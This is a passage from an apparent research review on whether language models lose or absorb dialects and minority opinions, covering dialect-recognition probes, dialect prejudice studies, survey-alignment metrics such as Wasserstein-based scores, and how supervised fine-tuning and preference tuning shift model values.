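Four models rated the Cairo version most likely about 80 percent of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B about half the time. The rest of the sentence was usually still in Sa'idi, so the models favored the Cairo form even where it didn't fit. When the Cairo version ranked first, the Sa'idi version ranked above the meaningless one in around 90 percent of cases. This is evidence against erasure, because the models still treat Sa'idi forms as Arabic, though as less likely than Cairo forms.

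On other sentences, four of the five models preferred standard Arabic to the dialects of Cairo, Alexandria and Aswan. The fifth, NileChat, whose developers had continued its pretraining on Egyptian text, preferred Egyptian Arabic to the standard but still favored the Cairo dialect over Sa'idi. More training text in a country's dialect may therefore mainly help the most prestigious form of that dialect.

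### Recognizing English dialects

Oh and colleagues found that language models mistook other national varieties of English for American or British English, which is consistent with absorption. They asked 17 models to identify nine national varieties of English in synthetic conversations. Claude Opus 4.1 identified Canadian English correctly 33 percent of the time and called it American 31 percent of the time. For Qwen3-235B, the figures were 15 and 69 percent. Models also tended to label Philippine English as American, but Irish, Scottish and Indian English as British. The errors therefore depended on how similar the varieties were, not only on which variety is most common.

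However, a wrong label doesn't show that the model has lost the dialect. Scots are British, so "British" is not clearly the wrong label for them, and a model may detect a Canadian expression without classifying it correctly. Recognition also improved with little training. After training on a tenth of the available examples, Qwen3-8B picked the reply in the right dialect 93 percent of the time in the shortest conversations. These examples came from the same generator as the test, but training on full conversations also raised accuracy at identifying six varieties in real texts from 39 to 58 percent.

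*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) provides a more direct test by comparing Standard American English with African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered reasoning problems in both dialects. A linear probe on the model's hidden state as it gave its answer identified the question's dialect with 99.0 to 100 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent by chance. The accuracy is much higher than the Arabic probe's partly because this probe had two options instead of 26 and used a state that could draw on the whole question. The probe might rely on a few telltale words, but its accuracy shows that the models had not merged AAVE with the standard by the time they answered.

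### Worse answers to the same question

The models did worse on the AAVE questions even though they could distinguish the dialects. Their accuracy was 3.1 points lower than on the standard versions, whereas random typing errors and similar noise lowered it by at most 1.2 points. In a separate test of larger and newer models, including GPT-5.5, Elle again found a gap in every model family.

Tokenization is an obvious possible cause of the accuracy gap, since AAVE takes slightly more tokens per word. Elle therefore had the models process every question one character at a time. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall, and the probe still identified the dialect with 86 to 99.6 percent accuracy. So how a tokenizer splits the questions doesn't fully explain the worse answers. But the models had learned from text with ordinary tokens, so tokenization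 could still have affected what they learned.

Elle also computed gradients, which indicate how each of a model's numbers would have to change to predict a text better, but did no actual training. If a model learned mainly from content, the gradients for one problem in two dialects should be more alike than those for two different problems. But the average cosine similarity was 0.35 for the same problem in two dialects, compared with 0.57 for unrelated problems in the standard language. Randomly deleting 15 percent of the characters in the standard version gave 0.36.

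Elle concludes that models find dialect harder to learn from. The average loss per token was indeed 0.56 higher on AAVE, so the models gave the actual next token a probability about 1.75 times lower on average. The cosines between gradients are harder to interpret. A model has to predict spelling and grammar as well as meaning, and unrelated problems in the same dialect share many spellings and grammatical forms. Their gradients could be similar for that reason, even if what the model learns about content transfers perfectly well from one dialect to the other.

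In the Egyptian study, changing a single feature from Cairo dialect to Sa'idi made little difference to accuracy on multiple-choice questions, from a gain of 0.1 point to a loss of 1.7. Individual answers were less stable. Of the questions that NileChat answered correctly in one benchmark's Cairo version, it got 35 percent wrong in the Sa'idi version. When Eida and colleagues started instead from the questions it answered correctly in Sa'idi, it got 32 percent wrong in the Cairo version. Most of these changes must be instability or lucky guesses, since they occur at similar rates in both directions.

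### Reward models and dialect

Preference tuning could push a model toward standard English if reward models consistently gave answers in standard English higher scores. Elle tested ten reward models by pairing the same correct answer with the standard and AAVE versions of each question. On average, answers paired with the standard version scored 0.43 higher on algorithm problems, while those paired with the AAVE version scored 0.08 higher on logic problems and 0.14 higher on planning problems. The difference on math problems was not significant. All these effects were small, and every reward model favored standard English on some topics and AAVE on others.

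These differences matter less for tuning than they seem to, because tuning depends only on the gaps between the scores of answers to the *same* prompt. Subtracting 0.43 points from the score of every answer to a question in AAVE would leave the tuned model unchanged. To find out whether rewards favor standard English, researchers would need to keep the question fixed and vary the dialect of the answer.

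Another of Elle's tests does vary the answer, but only by a single word or part of a word. When the prompt asked for "the greatest thing ever", reward models gave higher scores to words and word parts found only in the dialect samples, such as "wanna" and "lil", than to those found only in the standard ones, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Because these words also differ in meaning, the result is weak evidence that the models prefer dialect, but it doesn't suggest that they prefer the standard language.

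### Prejudice against speakers

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, measured what ten open-weight models associate with people who write in different dialects. They used 260 sentences in four versions: Standard American English, AAVE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Each prompt presented the writer as a possible tenant, neighbor or roommate, and the researchers recorded the log-probability of adjectives such as "reliable" or "messy". For each adjective $a$, they calculated

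$$q(a)=\text{score}(a\mid\text{dialect})-\text{score}(a\mid\text{Standard American English})$$

If "messy" scores −6.0 after the standard sentence and −5.6 after the Pidgin one, $q$ is 0.4, so the model assigns the word about 1.5 times as much probability when describing the Pidgin writer as when describing the standard one.

All ten models associated AAVE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English, and Pidgin fared worst overall. The models also stereotyped the two dialects differently, so they were not just treating both as nonstandard English. Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige than Pidgin, did better than Standard American English for tenants but less well in the more personal settings. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions and two native speakers checked them, but some of the results may still reflect how that model imitates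 Nigerian writing.

A model can replace a user's dialect with the standard language and show prejudice against its speakers in the same conversation. Abdullah and Orji describe a 2024 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 overwhelmingly answered in Standard American English, whichever of ten varieties the user wrote in. Native speakers of minority varieties, including Nigerian English, also found the replies more stereotyping and condescending than those to speakers of standard varieties.

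## What models say on opinion surveys and cultural tests

A single reply is enough to show that a model has replaced Darija with Modern Standard Arabic, but a missing opinion is harder to notice because any one answer may be an opinion that many people hold. Researchers therefore compare a model's answers to many questions with those of a surveyed population. On most of these tests, models concentrate on fewer answers than people do, and in English they lean toward secular and individualist values. This is good evidence that models express some minority views less often than people do, but few of the tests could detect whether models absorb those views into dominant ones.

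### From a survey to a score

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of American adults, each with lettered options. They recorded the probability of each letter as the next token, left out refusals and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one. They compared the resulting distribution over answers with that of the respondents.

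Survey options usually have an order, such as from "a great deal" to "not at all". The comparison therefore uses the Wasserstein distance $W$, the smallest total number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. The alignment between two distributions over a set of questions $Q$ is

$$A(D_1,D_2)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W(D_1(q),D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

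where $N$ is the number of options. A perfect match scores 1.

Suppose a survey asks whether a family may sell inherited land and offers four answers.

| | Always | If all the heirs agree | Only in an emergency | Never | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 40% | 30% | 10% | 20% | |
| Close model | 45% | 30% | 10% | 15% | 0.95 |
| Concentrated model | 95% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Absorbing model | 40% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
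| Even model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.87 |

The most common answer is "always" in the population and in both the close and concentrated models, so a test that checks only the most common answer would give both models a perfect score. The alignment score distinguishes them. In the close model, 5 percent of answers have moved three steps, from "never" to "always", so $W$ is 0.15 and the score is 1 − 0.15/3, or 0.95. In the concentrated model, nearly all answers have moved to one end.

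The absorbing model has lost the same minority answers as the concentrated one, but it scores much higher because it has moved them only as far as the heirs' proviso. Under the Wasserstein distance, absorption counts as a fairly small error because the replacement resembles the original. The even model scores higher still, although it contains no information about the population. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, also reports two distances that, unlike the Wasserstein distance, ignore the order of the options.

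The full distributions can at least show which answers replaced the missing ones, as long as the survey offers the similar view as an option. However, the absorbing model might not distinguish the trust from the proviso, or it might represent both distinctly but have learned to give a compromise answer. Survey answers alone don't show which is true, or whether the model represents the trust view at all.

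### Early results

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Overall, the models' answers differed from the US public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change differ from each other. The base model davinci scored 0.77 for similarity to both conservatives and liberals, while text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, scored 0.68 for conservatives and 0.72 for liberals. The tuned model was closer to liberals, but further from both groups than davinci was. This could be because it gave nearly the same answer to a question every time. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. Telling models to answer as a member of a group, without fine-tuning them on survey data, brought their answers only modestly closer to that group's.

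Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to international surveys, putting 2,556 questions to one Anthropic model. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, it assigned a very high probability to a single answer where people's answers varied more. For example, when asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it assigned the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy.

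Naming a country in the prompt could change which view nearly disappeared. About 31 percent of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and 42 percent said that it is acceptable. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model gave 73.9 percent to "unacceptable" and 0.5 percent to "acceptable". It almost dropped the more common Russian view in favor of a stereotype, whereas absorption into a national majority would have favored the more common view.

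### Letters, percentages and free text

A model can also report a distribution in words, for example by writing that 40 percent of a group would choose A. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared these stated percentages with letter probabilities, the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters, in three open models of 32 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered as people from each of 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. Stated percentages matched the survey better, with average alignment of 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for letter probabilities. The two methods were about equally good at finding the most common answer, so stated percentages did better because their spread was closer to that of people's answers. Average entropy, which is higher when answers are more spread out, was 0.77 for people's answers, 0.17 to 0.51 for letter probabilities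 and 0.83 to 0.87 for stated percentages.

This looks like output suppression, since the models can report a minority share that they rarely choose themselves. However, a tendency to write fairly even percentages would also improve the score, as the even model in the table shows. When no country was named, OLMo-3.1-32B's stated percentages matched Mongolians' answers better than those of all but one of the 66 countries and regions, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues found that Mongolians' answers are nearly even. The score therefore depends partly on how divided a country is, and a high score doesn't show that the model has learned anything about that country.

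When the models answered for a particular group, their stated percentages and letter probabilities also disagreed on the most common answer for 37 percent of questions. Liu and colleagues combine the two into one distribution that keeps the spread of the stated percentages but usually has the same top answer as the letter probabilities. This gives researchers a different estimate but doesn't change what the model writes.

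*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models' political answers changed when researchers rephrased the question or reordered the options. Santurkar and colleagues got similar overall results when they repeated their analysis with other prompts and option orders, so averages over many questions may be more reliable than answers to any single question.

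Letting models answer in free text avoids a survey's fixed options, but someone then has to classify the replies. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) has models answer as if in an interview and uses another language model to sort the replies into the survey's categories. That model's agreement with an expert was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The extra work can be worthwhile, because the values in a model's survey answers often differ from those in its ordinary replies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) cites this finding, from Röttger and colleagues (2024), as a reason to test everyday requests instead.

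### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

For the human half of the study, the polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 requests, such as a request for productivity tips or for help talking to one's mother, and picked the best of four replies to each. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the replies. One was its default, and the researchers selected the other three to represent two opposing values and a balance between them. In 70 percent of cases, the values came from the two axes of the World Values Survey, traditional versus secular-rational and survival versus self-expression.

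Each choice counted as 1 if the reply was secular or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented. A person's score on an axis was the average of their choices on that axis. In every country, the scores centered near the balanced point and spread out in all directions.

The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests 20 times each. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, so the results describe systems from early 2025. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was more or less secular, or more or less self-expressive, than the balanced one. In English, all 21 models scored almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41 percent of people scored at or above the lowest model scores on both axes.

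The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. Each person's score on an axis is based on about seven choices. Someone who picked at random among the three selected replies would score 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so part of the human spread may be chance. The main analysis also leaves out every case where a person preferred Llama's default reply. A model's reply counts as fully secular even if it is only slightly more secular than the balanced one.

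None of this explains why the models all lean the same way, or why they so rarely wrote replies that people often chose. When four replies were sampled independently from one model, 15 percent of the sets included a traditional reply and 30 percent included one oriented to survival. Making the sampling more random did not reliably raise these figures. Asking for four replies with diverse values in a single prompt raised them to 60 and 53 percent, even though the prompt didn't name any values. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have learned about these values but don't express them by default, which is output suppression.

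The lack of variety also affects preference tuning, because annotators usually compare replies that models have written. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues took prompts from PRISM, a preference dataset, and made three versions of the data, with replies from repeated sampling of Llama 3.3 70B, from 21 different models, or from Llama prompted for diverse values. GPT-4o played an annotator who always prefers one value, such as the traditional one. The researchers then adapted two Llama models to these choices using examples in the prompt, SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning.

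Models fine-tuned on the diverse replies beat the originals on the target value about 70 to 90 percent of the time, while those fine-tuned on either set of independently sampled replies did so only about as often as chance. Training on diverse replies from one model therefore instilled the preference better than training on ordinary replies from 21 models. The same GPT-4o judge chose the training answers and scored the results, so the win rates may reflect how GPT-4o classifies answers as traditional, but this applies to all three versions.

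Uniform candidate responses could also make suppression look like absorption. Suppose annotators on the land question see only "always" and "if all the heirs agree". Those who consider the land a trust will probably pick the second because it is less objectionable. The dataset then records them as supporting that answer, and a model tuned on it learns to offer it to them. This can happen even if nobody confuses the two views. Zhang and colleagues did not test this case, but their results show how often a minority's first choice may be missing from the candidates.

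The public dataset Community Alignment, built using the prompt for diverse values, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so researchers can see how annotators split.

### Moral judgments across countries

Zhang and colleagues found large differences within countries but hardly any between them, perhaps because requests for travel tips don't raise the issues on which countries disagree. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) studied moral questions, which do raise such issues. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* compares models with the World Values Survey in 55 countries and a 2013 Pew survey in 39. The researchers measured how much more probability a model assigned to a sentence calling,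 for example, divorce in a given country "always justifiable" than to one calling it "never justifiable", and averaged the results over several such pairs of phrases.

The models' scores varied much less between countries than people's did. The average variance was 0.075 in the World Values Survey and 0.138 in the Pew data, but only 0.004 to 0.032 in the models. The researchers infer that models compress moral differences. But they tested only five models, all with fewer than a billion parameters, including GPT-2 and a small version of BLOOM. The variances are also hard to compare, because survey averages run from −1 to 1, while the models' scores are differences in log-probability, which have no fixed range. Tripling all of a model's scores would raise its variance ninefold without changing which countries it rates as stricter.

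Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) got better results from some larger and instruction-tuned models in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*. Scores from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 2 9B correlated with the two surveys at 0.44 to 0.68. But size and instruction tuning did not guarantee a high correlation, which was close to zero for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B and clearly negative for Llama 2 70B. The GPT models may also have had an easier task, since they could state a rating directly while the other models' scores came from sentence probabilities.

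These correlations don't refute the claim that models compress cultural differences. Suppose three countries score −0.8, 0 and 0.8 on divorce and a model gives them −0.08, 0 and 0.08. The correlation is perfect, although the model has shrunk the differences to a tenth of their size. The correlations also pool all countries and topics, so a model that gave every country the same ratings could still do well just by rating theft as worse than divorce. To test knowledge of cultural differences, researchers would need to compare countries within each topic.

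Both studies compare models with country averages, which they acknowledge can hide disagreement within a country. If 70 percent of people rate the sale of inherited land at 1 and 30 percent rate it at −1, the average is 0.4. The average is the same if everyone rates it at 0.4, so a model could match the first country's average even if it had lost the minority view. For the World Values Survey, both studies also count missing answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1. If a fifth of a country's respondents decline to answer and the others average 5, the average falls to 4, and the country appears stricter than it is.

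A model can match the distribution of answers to every survey question and still miss a minority defined by an unusual combination of views. For example, it might produce the right share of devout people and the right share of people who strongly favor self-expression, but never a devout person who strongly favors self-expression. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) therefore also examines how answers to different questions correlate. It notes that calculating these correlations by demographic group still loses some information, and suggests having models complete whole surveys, with each answer depending on the earlier ones.

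### When the most common reply is the right answer

Many moral benchmarks score each answer as right or wrong. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) used four of them to test open models in six languages. The current version of the study covers 13 models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. On UniMoral, a set of dilemmas answered by speakers of each language, the models' F1 scores (a measure similar to accuracy, with a maximum of 1) were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Since the models were scored against those speakers' own answers, translation can't explain the gap.

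UniMoral scores an answer as correct if it is the one most annotators chose. If 70 percent say a family may sell and 30 percent say it may not, a model that answers in the same proportions is scored correct 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a model that never gives the minority answer is scored correct every time. This kind of benchmark rewards models for losing minority views, which a test of pluralism should detect. The English score could be high partly because models are better at finding the majority answer in English. A low score in Hindi could come from poor comprehension, more disagreement among the annotators or models favoring another group's values. Farid and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Russo and colleagues, who found that models reproduce human judgments better when people mostly agree.

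Models' explanations differed less between languages than their verdicts did. Farid and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, the best model overall. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges actions by their consequences, was the most common type in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duty came first. The models' choices also had few consistent links to the moral values that annotators in each language reported. These results are compatible with a dominant moral outlook that carries over between languages. But the study compares the types of reasoning with general descriptions of each culture, not with the reasons speakers of each language gave for their own answers.

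Studies differ on how much the language of a question affects a model's answers. When Durmus and colleagues translated their survey into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the model's answers did not become most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Zhang and colleagues found that some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented replies in Hindi. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, asked five open models for advice on 20 topics without any cultural cues. Even after the replies were translated into English, another model could usually match a reply to the culture associated with its original language.

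But a reply can refer to a culture without expressing the opinions common in it. A reply in Hindi may mention Indian food and festivals and still recommend what an American adviser would. Cultural benchmarks that ask for facts have a similar problem, because they test what a model knows about a culture rather than whose values it expresses. Jain and Chopra also translated questions from CulturalBench and found that Qwen3-14B's accuracy on a given country's customs depended on the language, which shows that the model can use its knowledge better in some languages than in others. A model may know that most Indian adults consider divorce unacceptable and never give that view when someone asks for advice about a marriage, or it may condemn divorce without knowing anything about India.

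### Telling similar opinions apart

Absorption should make a model confuse similar opinions. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) test something close to this in *PERSPECTRA*. They took 762 opinions on 100 topics from the debate site Kialo and used GPT-4o to expand each into five paragraphs in the style of Reddit comments. In one task, a model reads a paragraph and picks which of the opinions on that topic, about eight on average, it came from. For example, a defense of trophy hunting might come from the opinion that it helps conservation or that it benefits local communities.

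Nie and colleagues report that models usually recognize the correct side of a debate and make mistakes by choosing similar opinions on that side. The paper's figures support this for only some models. If models chose among the wrong options at random, roughly 40 percent of their errors would be on the correct side.

| | Exact opinion | Right side | Share of errors on the right side |
|---|---|---|---|
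| People | 90.6% | 94.3% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 85.4% | 95.0% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.6% | 92.4% | 54% |
| QwQ-32B | 72.0% | 80.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 81.2% | 25% |

The first two models seem to confuse similar opinions more often than chance would predict. GPT-4o and QwQ-32B more often chose an opinion from the opposite side or gave no usable answer. The test doesn't record how common each opinion is, so even the first two models' results can't show that rare opinions turn into common ones more often than the reverse. Some of the confusion may come from the paragraphs, because GPT-4o sometimes added points that belong to another opinion.

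In a second task, models counted the different opinions in a passage of several paragraphs. The best of the 12 models was exactly right 36 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for people. On the 47 passages that every model got wrong, 72 percent of the answers were too high and 25 percent too low. The models mostly mistook a rewording for a new opinion rather than merging distinct ones.

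A model can also leave out a minority opinion that is in its prompt. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gave models 1,000 opinions from Americans on a policy question and asked for a summary. Every model tested wrote summaries that represented people less well if they considered their own view a minority one. Gaps in the training data probably don't explain this, since the prompt contained the opinions. But a summary has limited room, and even one that gave each view space in proportion to its support would probably satisfy the minority less.

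## What happens to values during training

Surveying a finished model shows which answers are rare but not which stage of training made them rare, so researchers save copies of the model during training (checkpoints) and ask each one the same questions. In these experiments, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually sets the model's positions, often very early. Preference tuning can change them just as much, but it usually changes them less with common datasets because the answers being compared rarely differ in the values they express.

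### Supervised fine-tuning sets the defaults

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how the stances of four base models changed during training. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers took 550 prompts from the PRISM dataset, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Each checkpoint answered every prompt five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The researchers averaged these estimates to get the shares of support, opposition and neutrality for each topic, and defined drift as the change in a share over a stage of training.

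The stance a model learned depended on the supervised fine-tuning data. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and GPT-3.5, the neutral share of its responses on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training. When it trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the neutral share barely moved and the supportive share rose by 0.15. Although people choose both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, each shift matched the most common stance in the data: 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral, and 67 percent of the relevant Alpaca examples are supportive.

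In a sample of the neutral WildChat examples, 62 percent were refusals, which hide majority and minority views alike, and 38 percent gave a balanced account. The three categories are also too coarse to detect absorption, because a model could replace one reason for opposing something with another without changing the share of responses in each category.

Studies of the variety in models' answers in general show that no single training stage is always responsible for reducing it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and used text embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the share of the base model's variety that remained after each stage.

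| Version of Olmo 3 | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | | | 93% |

Think learned from reasoning written by just two other models and lost most of its variety at once. Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint and trained on examples from more sources, which brought variety back up from 38 to 62 percent before DPO cut it again. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a similar inconsistency in OLMo 2. It measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible continuations. SFT and DPO reduced this spread by 42 and 21 percent respectively in the 7-billion-parameter model, and by 15 and 26 percent in the 13-billion-parameter model.

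On the PRISM prompts, Think lost 78 percent of its variety. Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell which perspectives disappeared, if any. Think's answers still often contradicted one another even though their phrasing had converged, so some disagreement may have survived.

### Why ordinary preference data changes little

Bhatia and colleagues next tuned their models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using DPO, PPO (which trains against a separate reward model with a KL penalty) and SimPO (a relative of DPO that doesn't use a reference model). They report minimal to no drift. That fits their results on abortion better than those on climate change, where tuning on UltraFeedback raised support for climate action by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. Both changes are larger than the one Alpaca produced on immigration.

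Still, most stances moved less than we might expect from the theory of preference tuning. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the datasets, where the chosen and rejected answers usually express similar values and differ in length, tone or style. This fits the theory, because tuning changes the odds between two stances by a factor of $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward between them. If the comparisons reward neither stance, $\Delta r$ is 0, the factor is 1, and the shares stay where SFT left them. The calculation for the land question assumed that annotators compare "the family may sell" with "the land is a trust". If they compare a curt and a polite version of "the family may sell", their votes only teach the model to be polite.

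This doesn't protect minority answers much. If SFT has already made an answer very rare, preference tuning has little left to remove, and comparisons that never include the answer can't restore it.

To see what happens when the answers do disagree, Bhatia and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They made two versions of the data, one with the supporting answer always marked as preferred and one with the opposing answer always marked as preferred. The table shows how much the preferred stance gained in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had trained on WildChat.

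| Algorithm | Immigration, support wins | Immigration, opposition wins | Abortion, support wins | Abortion, opposition wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |

Preference tuning can override what a model learned in supervised fine-tuning. One model's answers on abortion were mostly neutral before direct preference optimization, but at least 90 percent opposed it afterward.

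Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences to the algorithms, and conclude that PPO largely preserves the values from SFT. But DPO's learning rate was twenty times as high as that of the other two, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of larger training steps. PPO also moved stances a long way from a different starting point. In the model that had trained on Alpaca, rewarding opposition raised it by 0.42 on climate action and by 0.50 on religion. (The paper prints identical changes for Llama and Qwen here, so one set is probably a copying error, but either would be an exception to the rule.)

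The small PPO changes also show that a training run can stop far from its optimum. With the study's KL weight of 0.05, a reward gap of only about 0.004 would move an even split by two points at the optimum. One stance won every comparison in this data, so a well-fitted reward should have had a much larger gap. The formula describes where tuning would end if it ran to completion, and many real runs end earlier.

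### Changing the mixture of opinions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the balance of opinion in the training data. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers. They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on eleven mixtures of the two groups' answers, ranging from 0 to 100 percent from one group. Every model started with SFT, and some continued with DPO, GRPO, or both. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers from the model and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

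On questions that the training data covered, all five training paths exaggerated the imbalance in the data. Counting only a model's top answer should produce some exaggeration, but it persisted when researchers used the full probabilities, even for SFT alone. The SFT loss by itself doesn't explain this, because it is lowest when a model's probabilities match the data. Having the models reason before answering brought their answers much closer to the mixture in the data.

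The researchers also tried to undo a preference. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture worked from every starting point, while DPO on balanced data left the model close to where it was. The formula predicts the DPO result, because evenly split comparisons give a reward gap of zero. It also explains why a stronger initial preference needed more opposing examples. If a model favors one answer by 9 to 1, the other answer must win 90 percent of comparisons to restore an even split at $\beta=1$, but only about 55 percent at $\beta=0.1$.

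Training paths that included GRPO sometimes couldn't restore the balance with any mixture. GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model samples, so an answer that has nearly vanished has almost no chance to recover. The groups in this study are large, and a view held by a few percent of people would nearly vanish sooner.

### Whether the model can still give the other side

In principle, a tuned model could stop volunteering a view but still explain it on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this using everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one end, and tested checkpoints on new dilemmas.

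SFT soon made the models choose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, which the training data had left out. As training continued, the models also became worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the other side. DPO and RLHF had both effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the models even worse at following that instruction. One-sided tuning can therefore reduce a model's ability to represent the opposing view, as well as its tendency to express it.

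Dierking and colleagues then asked the models which of the two actions matched a description of the opposing view. The models got this wrong on most of the questions where steering had failed, so the researchers conclude that the models mostly can't identify the view, rather than refusing to express it. The models may instead have learned to pick the trained action whatever the question. Some checkpoints that no longer chose the opposing action could still argue for it in their own words, although this ability also declined later. Fine-tuning on the recognition questions alone restored much of the lost steerability. This is evidence against complete erasure, though those questions may have retaught the distinction.

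There is less evidence about what changes inside the models. Yu and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models and found that the directions for moral foundations already existed before post-training, which altered them selectively and differently in each model family. Ramezani and Xu found that instruction-tuned models tend to show a larger mismatch between their general ethics and cultural norms, which also suggests some internal change. Neither study tracks a minority position across training checkpoints.

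### Fine-tuning on people's survey answers

Developers sometimes deliberately train a model on cultural values. *Aligned but Flattened* examines this practice in six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, using World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. Each prompt described a respondent by country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, and the model had to choose that person's answer to one of 31 questions.

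The study scores the similarity of two answers, $y_i$ and $y_j$, to a question with $N$ ordered options as

$$S(y_i,y_j)=1-\frac{|y_i-y_j|}{N-1}$$

For unordered options, the score is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 otherwise. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answers and the real respondents' answers. Diversity is the average dissimilarity between the model's answers for people from different countries. Both run from 0 to 100.

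Fine-tuning raised alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but diversity fell from 17.5–31.2 to 0.5–10.6. The respondents' own diversity was 37.9.

A model can raise its alignment, like its UniMoral score, just by giving everyone the most common answer. When the options are ordered, a compromise answer can raise alignment even more. The land survey illustrates this if we assume every country has the same split: 40 percent say "always", 30 percent "if all the heirs agree", 10 percent "only in an emergency" and 20 percent "never".

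| Model's answers | Alignment | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer for each person | 100 | 41 |
| The right proportions, assigned at random | 59 | 41 |
| "Always" for everyone | 63 | 0 |
| "If all the heirs agree" for everyone | 70 | 0 |

Unless a model can predict each person's view, it scores best here by replacing every other view with the heirs' proviso, so a measure like this rewards output that looks like absorption.

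The paper's figures only partly support its conclusion that fine-tuned models anchor to the majority. The models averaged 1.1 to 1.7 different answers per question, compared with 3.6 for people, but only 46 to 58 percent of their answers matched the most common human one. Gemma 2 gave almost everyone the same answer, but on about half the questions that answer wasn't the most common one among people.

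One question asked how much people trust those of another nationality. Nearly all the fine-tuned models always answered "do not trust very much", which 27 percent of people chose, instead of "trust somewhat", which 54 percent chose. The paper suggests that the models picked an answer close to most of the other answers. By the paper's measure, though, "trust somewhat" would have scored about 79 and "do not trust very much" about 74.

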